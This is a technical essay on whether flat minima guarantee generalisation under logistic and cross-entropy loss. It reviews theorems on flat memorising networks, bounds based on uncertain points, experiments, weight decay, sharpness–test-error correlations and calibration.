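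Other measures of flatness don't guarantee generalisation either. The diagonal entries of Kᵢ are all zero, so the trace of the Hessian is the average of p(1 − p)|gᵢ|², which is at most about (16γ + 1)e^(−γ). The highest loss within a small ball around the parameters also shrinks as γ grows. At γ = 10, moving the parameters by a distance of 0.1 in the worst direction changes each output by at most about 2.1, so the training loss stays below 0.0004.

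The objection about infinity is weak at these values of γ. At γ = 10 the parameter vector has length about 21 and the gradient of the training loss has length below 0.0005, so gradient descent with a step size of 1 would move the parameters by less than 0.0005 per step. The parameters are not at a minimum, but the sharpness there is low enough to satisfy the stability condition for every step size up to about 290.

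### How much depends on noisy labels

The flat network does badly at its training inputs only because fresh labels there can differ from the recorded ones. If they differ with probability q, its expected loss is

log(1 + e^(−γ)) + qγ

The value of q is ½ when the labels are coin flips and 0 when they have no noise. Without noise, growing confidence does no harm at the training inputs, but the network may still be wrong between them, depending on the shape of its graph and the true pattern.

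Fairly little label noise is enough to give the memorising network a high expected loss. Suppose that noise flips each label independently with a probability of 5%. A fresh label then disagrees with the recorded one when exactly one of the two has been flipped, which happens 9.5% of the time. At γ = 20 the memorising network has an expected loss of 1.9, compared with 0.20 for the best predictor and 0.69 for a model that always gives both labels a probability of one half.

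As γ grows, the penalty for confident mistakes grows without limit, which matters to anyone who relies on the model's probabilities. The error rate does not grow with γ. When labels are coin flips, every classifier is wrong half the time, so the memorising network's error rate is no worse than the best predictor's. When noise flips 10% of the labels, memorising them gives an error rate of 18% on fresh labels at the training inputs, against 10% for the best classifier.

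For the same reason, the loss on new data can rise without memorisation. If a linear classifier puts a few new points on the wrong side, lengthening w increases the loss on those points even when the direction of w is improving. Soudry and colleagues showed that the validation loss can rise in this way, and *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (2022) warns that the rise might be mistaken for overfitting. A classifier that is still improving and a network that has memorised random labels can both have a sharpness near zero, a training loss near zero and a rising loss on new data. Telling them apart requires knowing something about the labels or the function itself.

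### Existence, and what rescaling cannot do

Theorem 3.1 shows that flat memorising networks exist, but not that training finds them. Qiao and Wang say they have no guarantee about where gradient descent ends up, and in their experiments with larger data sets it generally stopped before reaching such solutions. The existence of these networks is still enough to refute the claim that flatness alone guarantees generalisation. A claim about only the flat solutions that training reaches could still hold, but supporting it would require knowing how training behaves as well as measuring sharpness.

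This result differs from the older argument about rescaling layers. Rescaling leaves the function unchanged and usually can't reduce the sharpness below some positive value. Raising γ changes the function by making its outputs grow, which also changes the risk, and the sharpness can get arbitrarily close to zero because the curvature of the loss itself goes to zero. In the three-point network, the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit have equal size, so its flatness doesn't come from an imbalance between the layers.

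Qiao and Wang credit Neyshabur and colleagues with observing in 2017, under cross-entropy and a different measure of sharpness, that flat solutions may fail to generalise. They describe their own theorem as a formal version of this "folklore".

Measures that correct for the size of the weights can still be sensitive to confidence. Relative flatness, for example, multiplies a curvature term for the final layer by the squared size of that layer's weights. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) notes that this measure can change substantially with confidence while the classifier stays the same. If a network classifies every training point correctly, scaling up its final layer makes the squared weights grow quadratically, while the curvature term shrinks exponentially.

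### Deeper networks and more classes

Networks with more than one input also have no positive lower bound on sharpness under cross-entropy. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) compared squared error and cross-entropy for classifiers of any depth whose last layer is linear and has a bias for each of K classes. With squared error averaged over the classes, the biases alone keep the sharpness at 2/K or above. Under cross-entropy, the corresponding block of the Hessian for one training point is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. Every entry of this block goes to zero as the probability of one class approaches 1, so the lower bound is zero, though no finite network reaches it, as in the linear case.

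A vanishing lower bound does not prove that the whole Hessian vanishes, since the other layers might keep it large. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, supply an upper bound for the outer-product term. Define the margin of a training point as the score of its recorded class minus the highest score among the other classes. Once every margin is positive, the largest eigenvalue of this term is at most

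2C²(K − 1) × the average of e^(−margin)

where C is an upper limit on how strongly the parameters affect the scores. The margins refer to the recorded labels, right or wrong, so the bound applies just as well to a network that has memorised noise. Morosini and colleagues do not claim that a single value of C holds in all deep networks, and confident networks often have large weights, which make C larger.

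If a network already fits its labels, C grows too slowly to keep the Hessian from shrinking to zero as the last layer is scaled up. Multiplying that layer's weights and biases by s multiplies every margin by s and changes no classification. The first and second derivatives of the scores grow at most in proportion to s, so the Hessian is at most a constant times s²e^(−sm), where m is the smallest original margin. This bound goes to zero as s grows. A network of any depth, with labels as random as one likes, can therefore be made arbitrarily flat under cross-entropy if its last layer is linear and it puts every training point in its recorded class at parameter values where its scores have second derivatives.

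## How low-confidence predictions restore a guarantee

The flat memorising networks are flat because they are confident at every training point. Qiao and Wang's positive results concern networks that stay uncertain at a substantial fraction of the points. The logistic loss still curves at those points, so bends in the network's graph raise the sharpness, much as they do under squared loss.

The results are for the same small network with one input. Qiao and Wang assume a true function f₀ for which the label at x is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−f₀(x))) and −1 otherwise. If f₀(x) = 0, the label is a fair coin flip, and if f₀(x) = 2, it is +1 about 88% of the time. The best possible predictor under logistic loss is f₀. In most of the theorems, the population risk is the expected loss on newly drawn labels at the training inputs, and the excess risk is the predictor's population risk minus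 that of f₀.

### Bends between uncertain points

Theorem 3.5 starts from a threshold γ > 0. The uncertain set contains the training points where the network's confidence is at most γ, and nᵧ is the number of these points. The theorem also uses the function

Γ(γ) = e^(−γ)/(1 + e^(−γ))²

Γ(γ) is the second derivative of the logistic loss at an output of size γ, whichever label the point has. It falls as γ grows, so the loss has curvature at least Γ(γ) at every uncertain point.

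Every training point makes a non-negative contribution to the outer-product term of the Hessian, the average of ℓ″(zᵢ)gᵢgᵢᵀ, so dropping the confident points and replacing ℓ″ with Γ(γ) at the others cannot increase the largest eigenvalue. The result is nᵧΓ(γ)/n times the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the uncertain points. That average would be the Hessian for an exact fit under squared loss if the uncertain points were the whole data set. By the squared-loss inequality, its largest eigenvalue is therefore at least 1 + 2∫|f″|wᵧ, where wᵧ is the earlier weight function computed from the uncertain points alone.

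As under squared loss, the term with the Kᵢ can offset only a little of this. Because |ℓ′| at a point is never more than the loss there, the earlier limit of 2M on the eigenvalues of Kᵢ means that this term lowers the sharpness by at most 2ML, where L is the training loss and the inputs lie in [−M, M]. Putting the two together gives

1 + 2 ∫ |f″(x)| wᵧ(x) dx ≤ n/(nᵧΓ(γ)) × (sharpness + 2ML)

For a stable solution, 2/η can replace the sharpness. Qiao and colleagues proved an inequality of the same form for squared loss, but without the factor in front, because squared loss gives every point full weight. Both results require that no knot lies on a training input, and both hold for any number of hidden units.

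The weight wᵧ is zero outside the range of the uncertain points and positive inside it, even where the network is confident. Suppose half the uncertain points lie near −0.8, the other half lie near 0.8, and the network is confident in the middle. Then wᵧ is about 0.26 at x = 0, compared with 0.14 when the uncertain points are spread evenly over [−1, 1]. It is larger because a unit with its knot at 0 is active on half of the uncertain points, and all of those are far from the knot. However, a confident stretch in the middle also makes nᵧ smaller, which makes the factor in front larger.

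### Choosing the threshold

The table shows how quickly Γ falls. Its last column applies Theorem 3.5 to the network that joins a hundred alternating labels with straight lines and outputs γ or −γ at each training point.

| γ | Probability given to the favoured label | Γ(γ) | 1/Γ(γ) | Sharpness of the alternating fit is at least about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 | – |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 5.1 | 280 |
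| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 | 300 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 | 48 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 0.66 |

A network that memorises these labels while staying uncertain is very sharp. With outputs of ±2, gradient descent can settle on it only if the step size is below about 0.007. The bound on sharpness rises slightly at first because larger outputs need larger bends, but it has almost disappeared by γ = 10.

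A higher threshold puts more points in the uncertain set and usually spreads them over a wider range, which tightens the limit on roughness, but it also raises 1/Γ(γ) roughly like e^γ, which loosens it. In one example, inputs are spread evenly over [−1, 1], and the network's confidence is at most 1 on the middle half of the range, at most 2 on the middle 80% and at most 5 everywhere. The factor n/(nᵧΓ(γ)) is then 10.2 at γ = 1, 11.9 at γ = 2 and 150 at γ = 5. The lowest threshold has the smallest factor, but its uncertain points are bunched in the middle, which makes wᵧ smaller. At the centre, the limit with γ = 2 is about 30% tighter than with γ = 1 and about ten times tighter than with γ = 5.

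The inequality holds for all thresholds at once, so one can choose γ after seeing the trained network. At γ = 0, usually no training points qualify, because few networks output exactly 0 at a training point.

### Why the memorising network satisfies the inequality

Let G be the size of the memorising network's outputs at the training points. For any threshold below G, the uncertain set is empty and the inequality gives no information. For a threshold of G, every point is in the set and the factor in front is 1/Γ(G), which is about e^G. The sharpness and the training loss both contain a factor of e^(−G), so the exponentials cancel and the right side is of order n²G. The weighted roughness of a network that memorises random labels is also of order n²G, so the two sides stay in proportion however large G becomes.

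For example, in the three-point network from the previous section with G = 10, the left side of the inequality is about 26 and the right side is about 150. Doubling G roughly doubles both sides.

Qiao and Wang conclude from this example that the exponential penalty for a high threshold is necessary. If the factor in front grew only like e^(γ/2), the right side would shrink to zero as G grew, while the left side would keep growing. The memorising network would then violate the inequality. A better proof could improve the constants, but it could not make Theorem 3.5 rule out flat memorisation by confident networks.

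### Matching the network's uncertain points to the true ones

Theorem 3.5 allows the uncertain set to be empty. Qiao and Wang therefore also assume that the network's excess risk is at most some ε(n), which tends to zero as the number of training points n grows. This convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

This assumption limits how confident the network can be where the labels are noisy. At a single input, the expected loss is lowest when the output equals f₀(x), and its curvature at an output z is Γ(|z|), whatever the true probability. Overconfidence therefore raises the expected loss. If f₀(x) = 1 and the network outputs 2, the excess loss at that point is about 0.083. If f₀(x) = 9 and the network outputs 10, the excess is only about 0.000045, because the two probabilities are almost the same. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) proves that the excess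 logistic risk is at least twice the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. An excess risk of 0.01 therefore means that the root-mean-square error of the probabilities is at most about 7 percentage points.

To compare the two uncertain sets, Qiao and Wang allow a margin ζ between 0 and γ. Call a training point misplaced if |f₀| is at most γ − ζ but the network's confidence is above γ, or if |f₀| is above γ + ζ but the network's confidence is at most γ. Every misplaced point adds at least Γ(γ + ζ)ζ²/4 to the total excess loss, and no point subtracts anything, because f₀ is the best output everywhere. The share of misplaced points is therefore at most

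4ε(n)/(ζ²Γ(γ + ζ))

With γ = 2 and ζ = 1, this is about 89ε(n). At an excess risk of 0.01, up to 89% of the points could still be misplaced, so the limit gives almost no information. It falls to 9% at an excess risk of 0.001 and to 0.9% at 0.0001. A smaller margin eventually makes the two sets match more closely, but the share of misplaced points takes longer to become small.

Theorem 3.6 uses this limit to remove the network's own outputs from the factor and the weight in Theorem 3.5. The share of points in the network's uncertain set is at least the share with |f₀| ≤ γ − ζ, minus the misplaced share. The theorem also replaces wᵧ with a smaller weight that covers the worst case, where the misplaced points are the outermost ones. As n grows, the corrections vanish, and the resulting limit on weighted roughness depends only on the network's sharpness and training loss, f₀, and the distribution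 of the inputs.

### From a slow rate to a fast one

Theorem 3.7 turns the limit on roughness into a bound on the excess risk within an interval. It needs all of the following:

- The inputs are independent draws from one distribution on [−M, M], and f₀ generates the labels as described above.
- The network is a stable solution for step size η, and no knot lies on a training input.
- Its excess risk over all the training inputs tends to zero as n grows.
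- For some choice of γ and ζ, the weight from Theorem 3.6, multiplied by Γ(γ) and by the share of uncertain points, stays above a positive constant κ throughout the interval with high probability.
- The outputs of the network and of f₀ are at most B in absolute value.
- On the training points in the interval, the network's loss is no higher than that of f₀.
- The roughness of f₀ is at most (1/η + M(1 + B))/κ.

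Under these conditions, the excess risk on the interval is, with high probability, at most of order n^(−2/5), where n is now the number of training points in the interval. This holds for any number of hidden units. Having ten times as many points in the interval reduces the bound by a factor of about 2.5.

If the network's outputs are at most B, its logistic loss is at most 1 + B, so Theorem 3.6 bounds its roughness on the interval by the same number that bounds the roughness of f₀. The counting argument used for squared loss then shows that each function's training loss is within about n^(−2/5) of its population risk. Since the network's training loss is no higher than that of f₀, its population risk can exceed that of f₀ by at most the sum of these two gaps.

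The exponent cannot be compared with the n^(−4/5) of the squared-loss theorem, because that theorem bounds a squared distance from the true function instead of the excess risk.

Qiao and Wang describe the rate as near-optimal, but the result they cite supports this only indirectly. *Nonparametric Classification on Low Dimensional Manifolds using Overparameterized Convolutional Residual Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a lower bound of order n^(−2/5) for functions of one input with this degree of smoothness. That bound applies to the 1-Lipschitz error, which changes at most in proportion to the output. Excess logistic risk grows with the square of the distance from f₀ when the distance is small, so the bound does not rule out a faster rate for it.

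The bound shrinks no faster than η^(−1/5) as the step size η grows, so a tenfold increase in η lowers the bound by at most 37%. But as with squared loss, if the step size is too large, there may be no stable solution that fits the data as well as f₀ does.

### A guarantee from small parameters

Theorem 3.2 does not involve flatness at all. Let |θ| be the length of the vector of all the network's parameters. Each hidden unit's change of slope, |uv|, is at most (u² + v²)/2, so the roughness of the whole graph is at most |θ|²/2. The same counting argument then shows that, with high probability, the generalisation gap is at most of order

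(|θ|/n)^(2/5)

for every network with outputs of at most B and |θ| of at least 1, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on B and M. The theorem covers the whole range of the data, including the edges, and a version of it holds for new inputs as well as fresh labels. It is one of several known guarantees based on the size of the weights, and it gives a reason to expect weight decay to help.

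Memorisation requires parameters just large enough to make this bound useless. Any network that outputs ±G on n alternating labels has a roughness of at least 2(n − 1)(n − 2)G, so |θ| must be at least about 2n√G. For 100 labels and G = 10, that is about 620. The ratio |θ|/n is therefore always at least about 2√G, so the bound doesn't shrink with more data.

Corollary 3.3 combines this result with Theorem 3.7. It replaces the assumption about excess risk with the condition that |θ| grows no faster than n^(1−α) for some α > 0. If the training loss is also no higher than f₀'s, Theorem 3.2 implies that the excess risk over the whole data set falls at least as fast as n^(−2α/5), up to logarithmic factors. Theorem 3.7 then improves the rate to n^(−2/5) on an interval that approaches the span of f₀'s uncertain region as n grows. The corollary states the condition of low training loss only for that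 interval, but the lemma used to prove it also requires low training loss on the whole data set.

With α = 0.1, the first rate is n^(−0.04), so halving the bound takes about 34 million times as much data. At the rate n^(−2/5), it takes less than six times as much.

However, if the parameters stay bounded as n grows, Theorem 3.2 already gives n^(−2/5) on the whole range, and flatness does not improve the rate. Theorem 3.7 is most useful when the parameters grow with the data, or when the graph is much rougher near the edges than in the middle.

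### Does assuming a vanishing excess risk beg the question?

The theory is meant to show that a trained network will do well on new data, but assuming that the excess risk vanishes already assumes this. That assumption alone also excludes the memorising network. With coin-flip labels and outputs of ±10, that network has an excess risk of about 4.3 however much data there is.

Qiao and Wang reply that their assumption is weaker than their conclusion. They assume that the excess risk falls at some rate, however slow, and conclude that it falls at a rate of n^(−2/5), which they call "weak to strong" generalisation. This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, since an excess risk that falls like n^(−0.04) does not by itself imply one that falls like n^(−0.4). The faster rate comes from flatness, which limits how much the graph can bend where the network is uncertain.

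The result is less satisfying as a guarantee for a particular trained model. Its assumption concerns the distance between the network's risk and that of an unknown f₀, so we can't check it by measuring sharpness or from the training loss alone. We need either new data or a separate theorem about how the network was trained.

Ji and his co-authors proved that, if training stops early enough, gradient descent on a ReLU network with one hidden layer can bring the excess logistic risk to zero for any distribution with bounded inputs, however noisy the labels. Their proof trains only the incoming weights and keeps them near their random starting values. When nothing is known about the best stopping point, the proof requires a very wide network. One choice of settings it allows uses about n^6.7 hidden units for n data points, which is more than 10 trillion for a hundred data points.

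In their set-up, flatness does not affect which solution is chosen. The gradient of the output has length at most ρ, a scale factor, and the loss has curvature at most ¼, so the sharpness never exceeds ρ²/4. Their step size of 4/ρ² puts the stability limit at ρ²/2, so every setting of the weights is flat enough to be stable. The result shows that networks can meet the assumption on noisy data, but they do so because of early stopping.

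Ji and colleagues also proved a result that shows how much the assumption rules out. It covers any rule with one input that fits every label and keeps the same sign between neighbouring points with the same label. If the labels are noisy, the error rate of every such rule stays above the best possible one by a fixed amount, no matter how much data there is. This is because some neighbouring points both have the less likely label, and the rule makes the worse prediction everywhere between them. If noise flips 10% of the labels, this happens for about 1% of neighbouring pairs. They also show that the excess logistic risk is at least half the square of the excess error rate, so it can't vanish for these rules either.

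For networks with bounded outputs, Theorem 3.5 removes the need for an assumption about excess risk. If no output is larger than B, every training point belongs to the uncertain set at γ = B. The theorem then bounds the weighted roughness of every stable solution, with a leading factor of 1/Γ(B), and the rest of the proof of Theorem 3.7 works as before. The conditions on the training loss and on the roughness of f₀ are still necessary. The final bound gains a factor of (1/Γ(B))^(1/5), which is about 1.6 for B = 2, 2.7 for B = 5 and 7.4 for B = 10.

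This argument also shows how confident predictions can become before the guarantee is lost. If B grows with the data as β log n, then 1/Γ(B) is about n^β, and the bound on the excess risk is of order n^(−(2−β)/5), up to logarithmic factors, which shrinks as long as β is below 2. The memorising network stays flat as n grows only if its outputs grow at least as fast as about 2 log n, so the argument fails at about the level of confidence where flat memorisation becomes possible. The assumption of vanishing excess risk is therefore less essential than it first appears. When B is fixed, that assumption improves the constants but not the rate.

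### Outside the uncertain region

The share of the data that the fast rate covers depends on how noisy the labels are. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over [−1, 1] and f₀(x) = 10x. Then |f₀| is at most 2 only for inputs between −0.2 and 0.2, a fifth of the data. Even at x = 0, the limit on roughness is about 28 times looser than it would be if |f₀| were at most 2 everywhere. Outside that range, a threshold of 2 gives no limit in the long run. A threshold of 5 widens the range to inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, but it raises 1/Γ(γ) from 9.5 to 150.

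The slow rate still applies to the rest of the data. No point can have a negative excess loss, so any part that makes up a share s of the training points has an average excess risk of at most ε(n)/s. This bound can permit a good deal of overfitting. For example, in a region where f₀ = 5, about 0.7% of the labels are −1. A network that outputs 5 at the points labelled +1 and −5 at the others has memorised every label there, yet its excess risk in that region is only about 0.033. If ε(n) falls slowly, the assumption may not exclude this network until the data set is very large.

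The theorems also don't rule out errors between the training inputs, because they measure excess risk using fresh labels only at those inputs. Where the limit on roughness holds, the graph can swing only a little between neighbouring points. Outside the uncertain region, it could cross zero and come back between two inputs where the network is confidently right, without changing the excess risk.

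Qiao and Wang's main experiments avoid these problems because their true function stays between −1 and 1. The less likely label therefore has a probability of at least 27% at every input, and the whole range of the data counts as uncertain at a threshold of 1.

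## What training with logistic and cross-entropy loss reaches in practice

Qiao and Wang ran experiments to see which solutions gradient descent reaches, a question their theorems leave open. Their true function is tent-shaped, rising from −1 at x = −2 to 1 at x = 0 and falling back to −1 at x = 2. They took 80, 160 or 400 evenly spaced inputs and drew one noisy label for each. They then trained networks with 400 hidden units from random starting weights, using step sizes from about 1 to 0.01.

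In these runs, gradient descent stopped at finite functions instead of making the outputs grow without limit. With a step size of 0.8 or 1, the learned function was simple and smooth. Smaller steps gave a lower training loss and a rougher function that began to follow the noise, and the sharpness came close to the limit of 2/η. The excess risk and the excess error rate were both U-shaped in the step size. At a fixed step size, more data brought the excess risk quickly towards zero without making the function rougher.

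The runs also met two conditions of the theorem that gives the fast rate: the training loss was always below that of the true function, and the excess risk shrank as the data grew. The runs covered only one true function and three data set sizes, but they suggest that the conditions are plausible.

In the earlier experiments with squared loss, large steps left only a few hidden units active. Under logistic loss, many units stayed active even with large steps, but many of them shared the same threshold, so the graph still had few knots.

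### Ten points and a network that memorises them

Gradient descent sometimes finds the flat memorising networks. Qiao and Wang took ten evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, gave them random binary labels, and trained a network with 20 hidden units from random weights for 100,000 steps at a step size of η = 1. The network soon fitted every label, and its training loss went to zero. Its sharpness also fell towards zero, with some rises on the way, rather than settling around the limit of 2/η = 2 as it would at the edge of stability.

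Their Theorem 3.5, which limits roughness between uncertain points, probably explains why ten points behave so differently from 80. A network that starts with small outputs has to pass through moderate ones before it can become confident, and the logistic loss still curves strongly there. Suppose a network outputs ±1.5 with the recorded sign at every training point and joins these outputs with straight lines. For ten coin-flip labels, the theorem then gives an average sharpness of at least 1.4, which still allows values below the limit of 2. For noisy labels from the tent, the lower bound is about 120 with 80 points, 500 with 160 and 3,000 with 400.

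A step size of 1 excludes all three of those larger networks. A step size of 0.01 has a limit of 200, which excludes only those with 160 and 400 points. This fits the results at small step sizes, where overfitting was severe with 80 points, less so with 160 and mild with 400. The account is rough, because the outputs may grow at different rates, and a lower bound of 1.4 does not prove that the ten-point network stayed below 2 throughout.

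Qiao and Wang also started training on the far side of this ridge. They used 80 points and networks with slightly more than 80 hidden units, whose outputs already had the correct sign and a size of about 5 or about 10. They then ran gradient descent for a million steps at the largest step size that did not diverge. The networks kept the memorising solution and very slowly became more confident. Their outputs grew more slowly when they started at about 10, and faster where neighbouring points shared a label than where the labels were mixed.

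The largest workable step size was 0.005 for outputs of 5 and 0.5 for outputs of 10, a hundredfold difference. The bound on the sharpness of the flat memorising network predicts a similar difference. For outputs of size γ, its main term is proportional to γe^(−γ), which falls by a factor of 74 between γ = 5 and γ = 10.

### Two ways to stay below the limit

Under Theorem 3.5, there are two ways for training to meet the low limit that a large step size sets. It can make the function smoother, which reduces the weighted roughness, or it can make the predictions more confident, so that the loss has high curvature at few or no training points. Qiao and Wang conclude that large steps can work in either way and that the starting weights may determine which one occurs. They leave the question of how this happens to future work.

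Only a smoother function protects against noisy labels, and low sharpness does not show whether the function has become smoother. The outputs at the training points do show this, and computing them takes almost no computation.

Linear logistic regression has no roughness to reduce, so sharpness can fall only through more confident predictions. If the data are separable and no input vector is longer than 1, the sharpness never exceeds the training loss. A step size of 100 limits the sharpness to 0.02, and any separating set of weights meets that limit once it is scaled up enough to bring the loss below 0.02. A large step size therefore excludes no separating direction, however poorly that direction performs on new data.

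According to Qiao and Wang, work by Wu and colleagues (2023 and 2024) and Cai and colleagues (2024) shows that large steps can make gradient descent converge faster on linearly separable data. Galli and colleagues add that the 2024 proof by Wu and colleagues depends on the loss going up and down during training. Faster convergence is useful for optimisation, but it has no bearing on whether the labels were worth fitting.

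### Weight decay in deep classifiers

Weight decay limits how confident a model's predictions become, and on MNIST it made small models both sharper and more accurate. Granziol found the same in much larger networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

Granziol compared a 164-layer residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past groups of layers, trained with and without weight decay. Both versions fitted nearly every training label, with accuracies of 99.89% with weight decay and 99.99% without it. Weight decay raised validation accuracy from 73.12% to 77.36%, but it also made the network much sharper. The Frobenius norm of the Hessian, which is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues, was about 60 times larger. In a wider residual network with 36.5 million parameters, weight decay raised validation accuracy by more than five percentage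 points and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue by a factor of almost 30.

The same pattern appeared when comparing training methods. Gadam, which combines an adaptive step size for each parameter with weight decay and averaging of successive weights, did better on validation data than plain stochastic gradient descent. Its solution for a VGG network on CIFAR-100 was nearly 40 times sharper than the one from plain stochastic gradient descent, although their training accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other.

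Confidence may not be the only cause of these large ratios. The large networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard spread. Multiplying the weights just before such a layer by α leaves the network's function unchanged but divides the curvature along those weights by α², so halving the weights quadruples the curvature. Weight decay shrinks these weights, so it can make a network look sharper without changing any prediction. Logistic regression on MNIST has no such layers, and there weight decay raised the sharpness by only 29%. The direction of Granziol's result is probably right for the reason given, but the factors of 30 and 60 combine the effect of confidence with the effect of rescaling the weights.

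### Correlations after correcting for rescaling

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, removed much of this ambiguity. They used adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when each weight moves in proportion to its own size. This measure stays the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the function, but it still depends on how confident the classifier is. Once a model fits all its labels, adaptive sharpness under cross-entropy falls to zero as the weights grow. They therefore also computed a version after dividing the class scores for each input by their standard deviation, so that scaling the last layer has no effect.

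They compared models by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. If flatter models did better, sharpness and test error would have a positive correlation. They tried four kinds of model:

- **Vision transformers on ImageNet.** The 56 models differed in data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, and their test errors ran from 21.8% to 37.2%. Without the correction for confidence, the flattest models tended to have the highest error. With it, sharpness separated the models that used dropout and similar techniques from the rest, but it did not separate good models from bad ones.
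- **CLIP on ImageNet.** CLIP is a model that learned from images and their captions, and the comparison covered 71 fine-tuned versions and the original. Sharpness did not predict error on ImageNet. On sketches, artistic renderings and other unusual images, flatter models did consistently worse.
- **BERT on sentence pairs.** These 50 fine-tuned language models differed only in their random seed. On one test designed to expose shallow shortcuts, their errors ranged from 45% to 95%, yet the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04 on any of the tests.
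- **Small networks on CIFAR-10.** They trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers themselves and kept those with at most 1% training error.

Large models often stop training well short of a perfect fit, and away from a minimum the sharpness measure reflects the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. The CIFAR-10 experiment addresses this objection to the other three by testing models close to a perfect fit. Among residual networks with the same augmentation settings, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the residual networks, however, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure. For the transformers, it reached −0.68 without the correction for confidence.

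Confidence seems to explain part of the reversed correlations, since they were strongest where the measure did not correct for it. It can't explain them fully, because correcting for it did not restore a reliable positive correlation. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness largely tracked the learning rate, or step size. A high learning rate gives flatter solutions, which may go with better accuracy when training starts from scratch. In fine-tuning, it also overwrites features the model learned from a far larger data set, and the model then performs worse on unusual images.

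They also examined a weaker claim, that the flattest models generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. This is the closest of their hypotheses to a guarantee, but they found no support for it in any of their settings.

A small linear model shows why no single sharpness measure is likely to work everywhere. The model is trained with squared loss, and each coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ is the product of two trained weights. With a suitable adjustment for scale, the average-case sharpness at a perfect fit equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, while the worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. The sum is a good guide when only a few inputs matter, and the maximum is a good guide when many matter about equally. The right measure therefore depends on the true pattern, which is what one is trying to learn. On data where few inputs mattered, even the right measure had a correlation of only about 0.8 with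 test loss across 200 trained models.

### Minimising loss and sharpness together

In 2026, Galli and colleagues pushed sharpness as low as it can go, which training in the other studies may not have done. They used full-batch gradient descent with the largest steps that still allowed convergence. At each iteration, their method doubles or halves the step size until it finds the largest one that passes a test on the loss, which tolerates temporary increases. They tried six architectures on four image data sets, with 5,000 training images in each case.

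The main experiments used squared error, where the sharpness cannot fall below 2/K for K classes. Several runs reached this bound within the first hundred iterations and got stuck, with the accuracy of random guessing. These flattest points were saddle points, where more than 95% of the units in at least one layer output zero and hardly any gradient reached the hidden layers. When the step size η was below K, 2/η stayed above 2/K, so training could pass through slightly sharper regions, and it often ended with a low training loss and good test accuracy.

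Under cross-entropy, some runs also stalled early at a low sharpness. In others, the training loss, gradient and sharpness all approached zero, as one would expect once the predictions become confident. On CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, the runs that minimised both loss and sharpness had test accuracies roughly 5 to 10 percentage points lower than a rival method that reached neither minimum. Galli and colleagues conclude that training loss and sharpness together are not a good proxy for test accuracy.

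They add that 5,000 images may be too few to represent the underlying distribution, in which case no choice of optimiser could close the gap. This is a fair caution about the size of the effect, but it does not justify using sharpness as a certificate of generalisation, because a certificate that needs no extra data would be most useful when the data set is small.

### Calibration on old and new data

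Confidence is harmless if the classifier is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. Morosini and colleagues tracked this error and the sharpness while training a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on CIFAR-10.

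On the training data, both quantities were small at first, rose as training approached the edge of stability, peaked at about the same time and then declined. The table gives their average correlation over four learning rates for five training methods. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, takes its gradient at a nearby point of higher loss to favour flat solutions. AdamW adapts the step size of each parameter, and Muon evens out the size of an update across directions.

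| Training method | Correlation of sharpness with calibration error on training data | Correlation of sharpness with calibration error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Sharpness would have predicted calibration on test data very well for three of the methods, but hardly at all for AdamW and Muon. Muon produced very large margins on the training data, and its calibration error there fell almost to zero, but the network remained badly overconfident on test images. The training-set measurements do not distinguish this outcome from good calibration on test data.

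The theory shows why low sharpness and good training calibration are not independent. Once a network with K classes assigns every training point to its recorded class, its training calibration error is at least 1/K times and at most K − 1 times the average of e^(−margin). That average also appears in the upper bound on the Hessian's outer-product term, so growing margins push down both the calibration error and this term.

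The flat memorising network is an extreme case. It fits coin-flip labels with outputs of ±10, so its calibration error on the training data is about 0.00005. On fresh labels it is still more than 99.99% confident but is right only half the time, so its calibration error is about 0.5.

Lower sharpness did not improve calibration during training either. SAM kept sharpness lower than ordinary gradient descent did, but the calibration error on the training data followed much the same path and peaked at a similar height. Morosini and colleagues had more success with a training objective that favours margins that survive small changes to the input. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, this objective reduced the test calibration error from 0.065 to 0.019 with Muon and from 0.081 to 0.056 with stochastic gradient descent. With SAM, it reduced the error by only 0.003, from 0.020. Test accuracy rose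 at least slightly in every case.

### Flat regions where the network is confidently wrong

A network can also be flat at the very inputs it gets wrong. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, studied adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a classifier to err. They measured relative sharpness, a simple form of relative flatness. At a single input, it equals

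|w|² · |φ|² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where w holds the last layer's weights, φ is the vector of features that enters that layer and pⱼ is the probability the network gives to class j. The correct label does not appear anywhere in this formula. A confident mistake therefore counts as just as flat as a confident correct answer with the same weights and features of the same size.

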